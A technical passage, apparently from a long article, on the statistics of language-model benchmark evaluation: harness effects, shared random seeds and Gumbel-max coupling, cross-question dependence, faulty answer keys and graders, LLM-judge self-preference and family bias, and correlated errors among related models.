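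If every model uses the same harness, only the combination effect gets mixed up with capability. In the SWE-bench figures, this effect makes up $5/(81+5)$, or about 6%, of the apparent capability variance. If each model uses its own harness, the average harness effect no longer cancels, and the contamination rises to $14+5$, or 19%. The real leaderboard is close to the second case, since 93 of its 111 models appear in only one harness. Shuffling its scores would measure differences between complete agents and could not isolate the model's contribution.

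Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, are more pessimistic about comparing models. On nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they estimate signal shares of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Unlimited tasks would raise the figures for models by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. This upper limit has the same form as the 0.862 in the running example, with the model-by-harness variance divided by the number of harnesses. Most of these benchmarks used only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are uncertain.

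Bulut's small combination share doesn't contradict this. The share depends on how much the models differ, and the SWE-bench runs date from 2023 to 2026, with success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%. On the log-odds scale, the combination effect had a variance of 0.31, compared with 5.11 for models. Among models of similar ability, with a variance of 0.25, the same combination effect would exceed the model effect. Harness effects that matter little for measuring three years of progress can therefore still decide which of two new models ranks higher.

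Some harness effects come from limits that researchers can change. On a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, because Terminus 2 was slower and had been running out of time. Anthropic found that giving agents five times as much memory raised their scores on SWE-bench problems by 1.54 points. If every model gained equally, the effect would cancel when comparing models, but a model that runs programs needing a lot of memory would gain more. Loosening such limits until they rarely affect scores removes a source of shared noise that permuting the scores can't remove.

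## What happens when one random seed or one set of examples serves many questions?

Language models use random numbers to help choose their words, and a computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Two answers generated from the same seed use the same random numbers. Evaluators can share seeds in two ways, with very different effects.

If every model uses the same seed on a given question, they all get the same luck on it, which links the scores in that question's column of the score table. Some of that luck cancels when we compare the models, just as the question's difficulty does. If one model uses the same seed for every question in a run, the same luck may help or hurt it on many questions at once, which links the scores in that model's row. Using the same worked examples in the prompt before every question also links the scores in a row.

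### How random numbers become words

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Gumbel-max sampling draws a random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest total. An equivalent method draws each random number from an exponential distribution, divides the token's probability by it, and picks the token with the largest result. Both methods pick each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

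For example, suppose two models choose between four answer letters and use the same random numbers:

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | |
| Model 1, probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Model 1, probability ÷ random number | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.05 | B |
| Model 2, probability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2, probability ÷ random number | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 | A |

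B has a lucky draw here. That is enough to change model 1's answer but not model 2's, which favors A more strongly.

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, calculate how often two models agree under this scheme. If the models give token $i$ probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, they both pick token $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)}$$

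Adding this up over the four letters gives a 78% chance that the models agree. With independent random numbers they would agree only 40% of the time, and no method could make them agree more than 80% of the time. This upper limit is $1-D$, where $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Gumbel-max sampling always makes the models agree at least $(1-D)/(1+D)$ of the time, but this lower bound falls to zero as $D$ approaches 1.

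### The same luck for every model

Simulation researchers have long compared alternatives under the same random numbers, a technique they call common random numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply it to language models. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are two models' scores on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R_A-R_B)=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R_A-R_B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A,R_B)$$

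The covariance here is the part that comes from the shared random numbers, averaged over questions. Covariance from shared difficulty helps equally under both methods.

Take a question with only two possible answers, which the models get right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. With independent sampling, the variance of the difference is $0.24+0.25=0.49$. With shared Gumbel-max sampling, the stronger model is right whenever the weaker one is, so both are right half the time and the covariance is $0.5-0.3=0.2$. The variance falls to 0.09, and the same precision takes about 80% fewer samples. (With only two possible answers, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, an evaluator could skip sampling and read the probabilities directly.)

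They prove that, with more possible answers, sharing helps if the models are similar enough. For single-token answers with one correct token, the formula from Daliri and colleagues implies that sharing helps for any two models. If the odds against the correct answer are $a$ to 1 for one model and $b$ to 1 for the other, both are right with probability $1/[(1+a)(1+b)]$ under independent sampling. Shared sampling raises this probability to at least $1/(1+a+b)$.

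The size of the gain depends on which wrong answers the models give. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If both put the remaining probability on the same wrong answer, they always agree, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to zero. If they put it on different wrong answers, the variance falls only to 0.33.

Long answers benefit less from a shared seed, because once two answers differ, the same random numbers act on different sentences. If two models agreed on each token 99% of the time, their 200-token answers would be identical only 13% of the time.

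Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested three Llama models of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest, sampling each answer with ten seeds. On the college computer science questions of MMLU, sharing random numbers between the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. For very similar models, the saving reached 75%. On math and programming problems, sharing still helped similar pairs, such as the largest model and its 8-bit version, but made no difference for dissimilar pairs, whose scores were essentially uncorrelated. Among eight Qwen models, sharing saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of the pairs on college computer science, 61% on math and 32% on programming.

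*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with long, open-ended answers. It compared a small Qwen model with three later checkpoints from its training on 128 prompts, using a language model to grade the answers from 1 to 10. Shared Gumbel-max sampling reduced the standard error of the gains to between 0.83 and 0.88 of its value under independent sampling, so the same precision requires about 23% to 32% fewer samples. A second method reduced it further, to between 0.72 and 0.77. In this method, a checkpoint copies the original model's whole answer as often as the two models' probabilities allow, and draws a new answer otherwise. Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, uses the same kind of copying to let several systems share one piece of feedback when they make the same decision, and likewise expects little saving when the systems rarely agree.

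*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if two scores have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, each run with a shared seed is worth $1/(1-\rho)$ independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, one shared-seed run is worth ten independent runs. Sharing seeds has no effect if the correlation is zero, and is worse than independent sampling if it is negative. Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, but in an economic simulation whose seeds controlled the whole training process, so correlations for language models may be much lower.

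Sharing random numbers between two models only works if they have the same vocabulary, so that each token gets the same number in both, and if the evaluator has access to the token probabilities. It therefore suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than a public leaderboard comparing models from many companies.

Sharing also does not remove question-sampling noise. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of 6.3 points with independent sampling. Even if sharing removed all the rerun noise, the interaction between models and questions would still leave a standard error of 3.5 points.

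The within-question shuffle remains correct when models share random numbers. In the running example with 500 questions, suppose 0.10 of the residual variance of 0.15 is rerun noise, and sharing random numbers makes that noise correlate at 0.5 between any two models on the same question. Half of the rerun noise variance, 0.05, then comes from shifts that are equal for all models, leaving 0.10 of residual variance to affect the differences between them. The noise level falls from 0.0003 to $0.10/500=0.0002$, and the signal share rises from 0.893 to 0.926. The variance within each column also falls, so the shuffled variance reflects the lower noise and the estimated capability variance is still 0.0025.

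### Why win rates can change

Sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference between two models' scores, because each model still gives every answer with the same probability. But it can change how often each model wins, because a win depends on which answers appear together. In the two-answer example, the models with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 win 30% and 20% of their comparisons under independent sampling and tie in the rest. Under shared sampling, they win 10% and 0%. The gap between their win rates is 10 points in both cases, but with more than two models, the ranking by average win rate can change.

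Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one preferred and one worse answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the preferred answer, prompt 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the preferred answer, prompt 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average chance | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Average win rate, independent sampling | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
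| Average win rate, shared sampling | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

With independent sampling, model 1 beats model 2 on prompt 1 with probability $0.40\times0.52=0.208$ and model 3 with probability $0.40\times0.50=0.20$. On prompt 2 it beats them with probabilities 0.10 and 0.11, so its average win probability is 0.1545. With shared sampling, model 1 never wins on prompt 1, because the others give the preferred answer whenever it does. Its win probabilities on prompt 2 are unchanged, so its average falls to $0.21/4=0.0525$.

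Model 1 therefore moves from last place to first. Under independent sampling, most wins on prompt 1 are lucky, and model 3 gets the most of them. Sharing removes these and leaves only wins that come from a higher chance of giving the preferred answer.

The disagreement disappears if a tie counts as half a win. When every answer is either right or wrong, this score depends only on each model's average chance of being right, so both methods rank the models 1, 3, 2. Counting ties this way doesn't solve the problem for preferences in general. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge whose preferences among three answers run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If two models each give every answer a third of the time, either one can win anywhere from never to always, depending on which answers appear together.

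Real rankings have changed less. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the six Llama models' answers to 500 chat prompts. With independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version were statistically tied for first place. With shared sampling, the number of ties between their answers rose by 24%, and the original model alone ranked first. The order of the other four didn't change. The better win rate depends on its use. Independent sampling reflects how people compare two separately generated answers, while shared sampling is better at showing whether the models themselves differ.

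### The same luck for every question

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs for nine small models, each run on math benchmarks with 20 seeds. The smallest benchmark had 30 questions, and with 30 independent answers the standard deviation can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt{30}$, or 9.1 points. The figures above that are probably ranges between the best and worst runs. If they are standard deviations, the answers within a run were not independent.

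In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) ran single models many times to test for such dependence between questions. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so the model has the same chance of solving a given question every time. If its answers to two questions tend to be right on the same runs and wrong on the others, the cause must be something the questions share within a run.

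Ali's test starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with runs as rows and questions as columns. It keeps only borderline questions, which the model solves on 5% to 95% of its runs, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. If the questions are independent and the number of runs is unlimited, every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1. Shared patterns make some eigenvalues larger. If all $n$ questions correlate with each other at $r$, the largest eigenvalue is $1+(n-1)r$, which is 5.3 for 173 questions and a correlation of only 0.025. The test can therefore detect correlations that are too weak to see in any one pair.

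With a limited number of runs $R$, chance correlations also spread the eigenvalues out. For large tables of independent answers, the largest eigenvalue should be close to

$$\left(1+\sqrt{n/R}\right)^2$$

which is 5.36 for 173 questions and 100 runs. An eigenvalue clearly above this edge is evidence of dependence. The formula is a limit for large tables, so Ali also compared each result with 1,000 simulated tables of independent answers that had the same success rates.

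In twelve experiments, every answer had its own seed. They covered five models, three benchmarks and several temperatures, with 30 to 100 runs each. No eigenvalue rose above the edge, and the largest eigenvalues were all within the normal range of the simulations. Three further experiments made the questions in a run share something. In one of them, all the questions used the same seed. In the other two, the same five worked examples came before every question, with a new set drawn for each run. The table shows these three and one of the twelve for comparison, all with 100 runs on 500 MMLU questions:

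| Experiment | Largest eigenvalue | Edge | Variance of letter shares, relative to shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 2.56 | 2.74 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 10.00 | 2.69 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared examples | 4.77 | 3.86 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared examples | 11.31 | 6.89 | 11.3 |

The last column comes from a shuffle across runs of one model. A run's letter shares are the fractions of its answers that are A, B, C and D. Ali calculated how much these shares varied between runs, then shuffled each question's answers among the runs and calculated the variation again. This is the within-question shuffle with runs in place of models, so it breaks any link between questions in the same run.

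With a shared seed, the share of answers going to each letter varied 11.8 times as much between runs as it did after shuffling. The model gives its answer letter at about the same step on every question, so a random number that favors B on one question favors B on all of them. Such a run does well on questions whose correct answer is B and badly on the rest. These gains and losses nearly cancel because each letter was correct about equally often. The number of borderline questions answered correctly varied 0.83 times as much between runs as it would if the answers were independent, which is within the range of 0.61 to 1.09 found in the twelve experiments with separate seeds.

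A model that guesses evenly among four letters, using the same random numbers on every question, gives the same letter throughout a run. Two questions with the same correct letter are then always both right or both wrong. But the shared noise cancels in the average if each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions. The model then scores exactly 25% on every run, whereas its score would vary with independent guesses. If B were correct on every question, the model would score 100% on a quarter of its runs and 0% on the others.

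Shared examples affected Llama-3-8B differently. It tended to copy the letters of the examples' answers, and its number correct varied 1.51 times as much as it would if its answers were independent, which is unlikely to be chance ($p=0.001$). The effects of letter copying should mostly cancel out across questions, so some sets of examples probably also helped or hurt it on questions in general. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but pairs of its runs agreed more often on borderline questions when they shared an example.

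### How much reaches the average score?

The shuffle estimator depends on the average covariance between questions, so shared noise distorts it only if the noise doesn't fully cancel in the total score. The largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to whether it cancels. The shared seed produced an eigenvalue almost four times the edge, but it would hardly have affected an estimate of capability variance.

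The ratios for the number correct are more informative. In the running example, rerun noise with a variance of 0.10 contributes $0.10/500=0.0002$ to the variance of a model's average. If shared examples multiplied this contribution by 1.51, and affected each model independently, they would add about 0.0001. The within-question shuffle would include this in its estimate of capability variance, which would be 0.0026 instead of 0.0025. This error is small when models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. But if the standard deviation were 1 point, the true capability variance would be 0.0001 and the estimate would be about twice as large.

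Shuffling across runs can measure this error. For one model, the excess variance is the variance of its run averages minus the mean variance after shuffling each question's scores among the runs. The model's capability is the same on every run, so the expected excess is zero unless the questions in a run share noise. If each model has its own seeds and examples, subtracting the average excess across models from the capability variance estimated from a single run roughly corrects the error. If all models use the same seeds and examples, part of the noise is common to them and doesn't add to the variance between them, so subtracting the whole excess would overcorrect.

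The method needs many runs. If the averages were independent and roughly normal, the ratio would fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases with 100 runs, but between about 0.30 and 2.11 with ten. The method also can't detect effects that stay fixed across runs. If every run uses the same five examples or the same prompt template, the effect of that choice on a model can't be distinguished from the model's capability.

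Ali's finding of no dependence under separate seeds also has limits, because the eigenvalue test can miss dependence that matters. In some simulations, a weak influence on all borderline questions gave their scores a correlation of about 0.025. The test always detected this among Llama-3-8B's 173 borderline questions, but only 47% of the time among Qwen2.5-7B's 43, even though such a correlation would double the variance of Qwen's number correct. Comparing the variance of the number correct directly would almost certainly reveal an effect this large with 100 runs. The eigenvalue test also missed clusters of nine related questions in more than three quarters of simulations. Missing those is less serious, because nine questions that correlate at 0.1 would raise the variance of the number correct among 173 by only about 4%.

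The models in these single-model experiments had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the shared-seed experiment used only one model, with answers of at most eight tokens. A model that reasons at length reaches its answer at a different step on each question, so a shared seed probably links its answers much less, but Ali didn't test this. The cancellation also depends on a balanced answer key. On a yes-or-no benchmark where "yes" is correct 70% of the time, a model undecided on every question would score either 70% or 30% with a shared seed.

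Evaluators can get the benefit of shared seeds without this risk by calculating each seed from the question number and run number but not the model's name. Every model then gets the same random numbers on a question, and different questions get different ones. Giving every request the same seed does not achieve this. In vLLM, the program Ali used to run the models, each seeded request starts its own random number generator, so every question would get the same random numbers.

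## What do shared graders and wrong answer keys do to the split?

Every score depends on a grader as well as on the model's answer. Some benchmarks compare the answer with an answer key, and coding benchmarks run tests on it. Benchmarks with open-ended questions often use a judge, a language model that grades answers. The same grader is usually used for the whole benchmark, so a single flaw in it can affect many scores.

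### Four kinds of grading error

Suppose one judge grades every answer in the running example, which has 500 questions, a capability variance of 0.0025 and a residual variance of 0.15. We can write the judge's error on model $m$'s answer to question $q$ as

$$s + u_q + b_m + \varepsilon_{mq}$$

where $s$ is the judge's general severity, $u_q$ is its extra harshness or leniency on one question, $b_m$ is its bias for or against one model, and $\varepsilon_{mq}$ is an independent mistake. An error distorts the within-question shuffle's estimate only if it changes the average covariance between questions.

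| Error | Variance within a question | Covariance between questions | Estimated capability variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | rises | unchanged | correct |
| General severity | unchanged | unchanged | correct |
| Harshness on particular questions | unchanged | unchanged | correct |
| Bias toward particular models | rises | rises | too high |

Independent grading mistakes can still weaken the signal when answers are marked right or wrong. If the judge reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, a model with a true success rate of $p$ scores $0.05+0.90p$ on average. Every gap between models shrinks by 10%, so the capability variance falls to 0.0020. The noise level rises from 0.0003 to 0.00034, and the signal share falls from 0.893 to 0.857. The shuffle estimates all three quantities correctly.

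Severity cancels only if the same judge grades every model. Suppose severity varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each model has its own judge, severity adds 0.01 to the between-model variance, four times the capability variance, and the shuffle counts all of it as capability. If each answer gets a judge drawn at random from a large pool, severity becomes an independent error that adds only $0.01/500=0.00002$, and the shuffle counts it as noise.

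Even when one judge grades every model, the judge's severity may not affect all models equally. A strict judge mostly fails borderline answers, so a model that gives many of them loses more points. This uneven part of the judge's severity acts as a bias against that model.

A judge's bias toward particular models behaves like the model-by-template effect, so no rearrangement of the table can separate it from capability.

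### Questions on which nobody gets credit

If the answer key to an open-ended question is wrong, usually no model gets credit, because few models make exactly the same mistake as the key. Suppose this happens on a share $q$ of the questions. Each model's average then combines its normal scores on the other questions with zeros on these, so every gap shrinks by a factor of $1-q$ and the capability variance becomes

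$$(1-q)^2\,\sigma_c^2$$

With $q=6\%$, 88% of the variance remains, and the standard deviation between models falls from 5 to 4.7 points. A test that every model passes has the same effect.

The noise shrinks too, since fewer questions contribute to it. The signal share therefore falls only from 0.893 to 0.887, the same drop that deleting the 30 bad questions would cause. Such questions do little harm to a ranking, but they make the models look less capable than they are.

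Recent audits have found error rates well above 6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the total as 350 problems, so the revision found errors in 42% of them. If no model could have received credit for any of those problems, only 34% of the capability variance would have remained.

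OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others could pass incomplete work.

The best pass rate was 80.3%, so models clearly pass some of these broken tasks. Lax tests can't fully explain this. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves 24.7% broken in other ways. If no model could pass those other tasks, the highest possible score would be 75.3%. A model might pass them by guessing the unstated details or remembering the original project's code. Remembering the code could help on many tasks at once, and the shuffle would then count it as capability.

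### Keys that reward a mistake

One error in the program that generates an answer key can affect many questions. The reference answers for RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations, were computed without the rule that a certain amount can't fall below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored the rule, which changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Suppose half of the tested models also forget this rule but otherwise calculate correctly. They get credit on all 27 questions, and the models that follow the instructions get no credit for them. This adds $0.09^2\times0.25$, or about 0.0020, to the between-model variance. The shuffle would attribute nearly all of it to capability, because the same models gain on every one of these questions.

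Wrong keys on multiple-choice questions often favor weaker models, which choose wrong options more often. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and a weak model 50%, and they choose a particular wrong option 5% and 20% of the time, respectively. If the key marks that option as correct, the weak model leads by 15 points instead of trailing by 30. The question then correlates negatively with the rest of the benchmark, which lowers the estimated capability variance. If a share $q$ of the questions completely reversed the gaps between models, the variance would be multiplied by $(1-2q)^2$, so $q=6\%$ would leave 77% of it.

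*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses negative correlations between questions to find faulty ones. Its proof assumes the Rasch model, in which a single ability raises the chance of answering every question correctly, so no two questions can have a negative covariance in the whole population of models. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. But a benchmark that measures several abilities can have negative covariances even if every answer in its key is correct.

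Wang's all-pairs website, which compares every pair of models on a benchmark, offers a similar check. For each question it calculates Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs of models. A pair counts in the question's favor if the model with the better overall score also does better on that question, and against it if the other model does. The site reports the percentage of questions with a negative tau, along with the percentage that no model solved:

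| Benchmark | Negative tau | Never solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 24% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 18% | 39% |

The negative taus don't show that a quarter of SWE-bench Verified has bad tests. The standard error of the difference between two of the site's 150 models is typically 1.9 points, but only 0.22 points without rerun noise. The models must therefore be very similar, and may be versions of one model saved during training. If they were all equally capable, about half of the tasks with varying results would have a negative tau by chance. Wang warns that this much rerun noise makes it impossible to tell reliably which individual questions are bad.

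Negative correlations also miss many faults. *Eval-Arena*, an earlier project by Wang and colleagues, found a negative tau for 12.4% of MMLU questions but only 0.5% of those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Yet human reviewers had labeled 9% of the GSM8K questions in *Fantastic Bugs* (88 of 997) as invalid.

### Graders that reject correct answers

An automatic grader can be biased toward particular models even when it has no information about which model it is grading. One GSM8K grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". *Fantastic Bugs* reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because of grading problems like this. A model that always writes the cents loses points on many questions, and its low scores look like low capability.

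In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the grader or the question was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases. The automatic grader for PHYBench, one of the three, gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the answer key listed the equivalent $\sqrt6P/18$.

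The correction greatly changed the comparison between models. The physicists removed 13 of 100 PHYBench questions, and a language model took over the grading:

| | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The standard deviation of the three models' scores fell from 10.1 points to 1.4, partly because scores near 90% have less room to differ. The audit also favored GPT-5.6 Sol, since it could remove only questions that model had failed. But removing 13 questions could have narrowed the 20-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini by at most about 12 points, so the original grader must have caused much of the gap.

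### Why judge variance shares disagree

Studies report very different amounts of judge variance, partly because they measure different things. In one part of Messing's study, three judges rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in how severe the judges were explained 43.8% of the variance of the estimated overall safety rate. Disagreements over particular responses explained another 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording of the prompt explained 12.4%.

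Severity's 43.8% share matters for the claim that a certain percentage of responses are safe. Severity would cancel in a comparison of the four models that wrote the responses, because the same three judges graded all of them. The share also depends on the size of the study. Doubling the number of responses would shrink the variance from individual responses and raise severity's share to about 54%, even though the judges would be no less consistent.

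Messing's model has no term for a judge's bias toward a tested model, which is the error that looks like capability. It treats each response as a separate item, so this bias is mixed into the 16.7%, and the calculation assumes that it averages out over 141 items. But a bias toward one of the four tested models affects about 35 responses in the same way, so it doesn't average out when we compare the models.

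Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, asked whether judges or answers cause more of the variation in scores when a test is repeated. They collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems and graded each set three times. New answers changed a system's score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading did. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, although the paper labels them variances. The ratios of variances are about 2.6 to 9.6.

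But every regrading used the same panel of three judges, whose majority vote decided whether an answer contained each required fact. The small variation shows that this panel grades consistently, but a different panel might not agree with it. When Shaik and colleagues removed one judge, the other two reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the facts.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had language models from seven providers rate 1,946 earnings call transcripts on qualities such as sentiment and clarity. On average, 34.4% of the variance in ratings came from differences between transcripts that the seven models agreed on, 33.4% from some models giving higher ratings than others overall, and 32.2% from disagreements specific to particular transcripts.

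If we treat the transcripts as the tested models and the seven language models as the judges, the 33.4% is severity, which cancels in a ranking. The 32.2%, which combines rerun noise with the judges' biases toward particular transcripts, does not cancel. With one judge, the signal share for ranking transcripts is $34.4/(34.4+32.2)$, or 0.52, and averaging seven judges raises it to 0.88. These figures are averages across qualities that differ widely. The judges' agreement explained 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 4% for counting specific words, even though the instructions defined exactly what to count.

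| Study | Variance that the study divides up | Meaning of "judge variance" |
|---|---|---|
| Messing | error in one overall safety rate | differences in severity between three judges |
| Shaik and colleagues | changes in one system's score on repetition | one panel changing its verdicts |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | differences between single ratings | differences in severity between seven judges |

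None of these figures can be used to correct another benchmark's signal share, because that correction would require the variance of each judge's bias toward the tested models.

### Do judges favor their own family?

Measuring this bias requires several judges to grade the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. The answer's quality cancels out because both ranks are for the same text.

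All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The bias was harder to see in weak models. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its competitors, but this was still 0.73 places better than the other judges ranked it.

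The judges ranked the answers without seeing which model had written each one. When they were shown the names on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names doesn't prevent it. Judges probably respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would use.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges also favor other models from their family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers by models from all four, but never graded their own answers. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three, with an average difference of 6.7 points.

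Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family and found the same lift for Qwen and Yi, 7.6 points. A simpler comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, would have been misleading because Qwen's answers were the best on average and Yi's were the worst. It would have made the Qwen judge appear strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased.

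Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this in a statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. The paper reports this as an association, because text that is easier to predict may also be better in ways that raise a judge's rating.

The family lift is large enough to distort an estimate of capability variance. Averaged over the four judges, the families' support had a variance of about 0.0028. With a single judge, a 6.7-point lift for one of the four families would add about 0.0011 to that. Family preference would make up almost 30% of the apparent capability variance, and shuffling that judge's scores couldn't reveal it.

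Other evidence is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every judge it tested on tasks with images favored its own output, and that nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed a positive bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. But it checked whether failure rates were lower in a judge's own family than in other families, and differences in answer quality can hide a bias in that comparison, as they did for Yi.

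### What several judges can remove

Suppose $J$ judges grade every answer. We can split judge $j$'s bias toward model $m$ into a part $\beta_m$ that all judges share and a part $\delta_{jm}$ that is specific to that judge. If the biases are unrelated to capability and the specific parts are independent, then with unlimited questions the variance of the models' average scores is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{J}$$

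Averaging over judges shrinks only the last term. We can also keep that term out of the estimate of capability variance by using only covariances between scores with different judges and different questions. The block shuffle with several templates uses the same idea.

The specific biases of real judges are not independent when the judges belong to the same families as the tested models. In a panel with one judge from each of Awuni and colleagues' four families, each family gets a quarter of its own lift, or 0.9 to 2.1 points. Most of this cancels when we compare those four families with each other. A model from a fifth family would have no judge from its own family, which would put it at a disadvantage against all four.

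Evaluators could instead exclude each judge's verdicts on models from its own family. But different panels would then grade different models, so the judges' severity would no longer cancel out. Evaluators would have to estimate each judge's severity from the models that other judges also graded, and subtract it.

Comparing a panel's judges with each other cannot remove their shared bias $\beta_m$. Awuni and colleagues define family preference so that it averages to zero across judges. If all four judges overrate Qwen by 5 points, those points therefore become part of Qwen's apparent quality.

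Length may cause a bias of this kind. In the medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places, even among answers by the same model. Longer answers may be more complete, or the judges may just favor long answers. The physicians' review that could help settle this was unfinished.

Human experts can measure a shared bias by grading a random sample of each model's answers, although they may have biases of their own. This takes a lot of work. If the experts and the panel disagree on 16% of right-or-wrong verdicts, 200 expert grades per model estimate its bias with a standard error of about 2.8 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600.

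## What do related models do to error bars and significance tests?

Many models on a leaderboard are related. Companies release several sizes and versions of one model, and developers build new models from existing ones or train them on another model's answers. Related models tend to fail on the same questions. This doesn't bias the shuffle's estimate of capability variance among the tested models, because the estimate stays unbiased under any dependence between different models' residuals on the same question. But related models can still make error bars and significance tests wrong, because these depend on more than an unbiased variance estimate.

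### How alike are the errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more.

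More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Models from different companies can also be closely related without this being obvious. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that models are related, because a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated models too. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect, since every model that knows the right answer is then marked wrong for the same choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options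 by using the wrong answers of all the other models as a baseline. After this correction, pairs of models whose answers to chat prompts were more similar in structure still shared more wrong answers on each of ten benchmarks.

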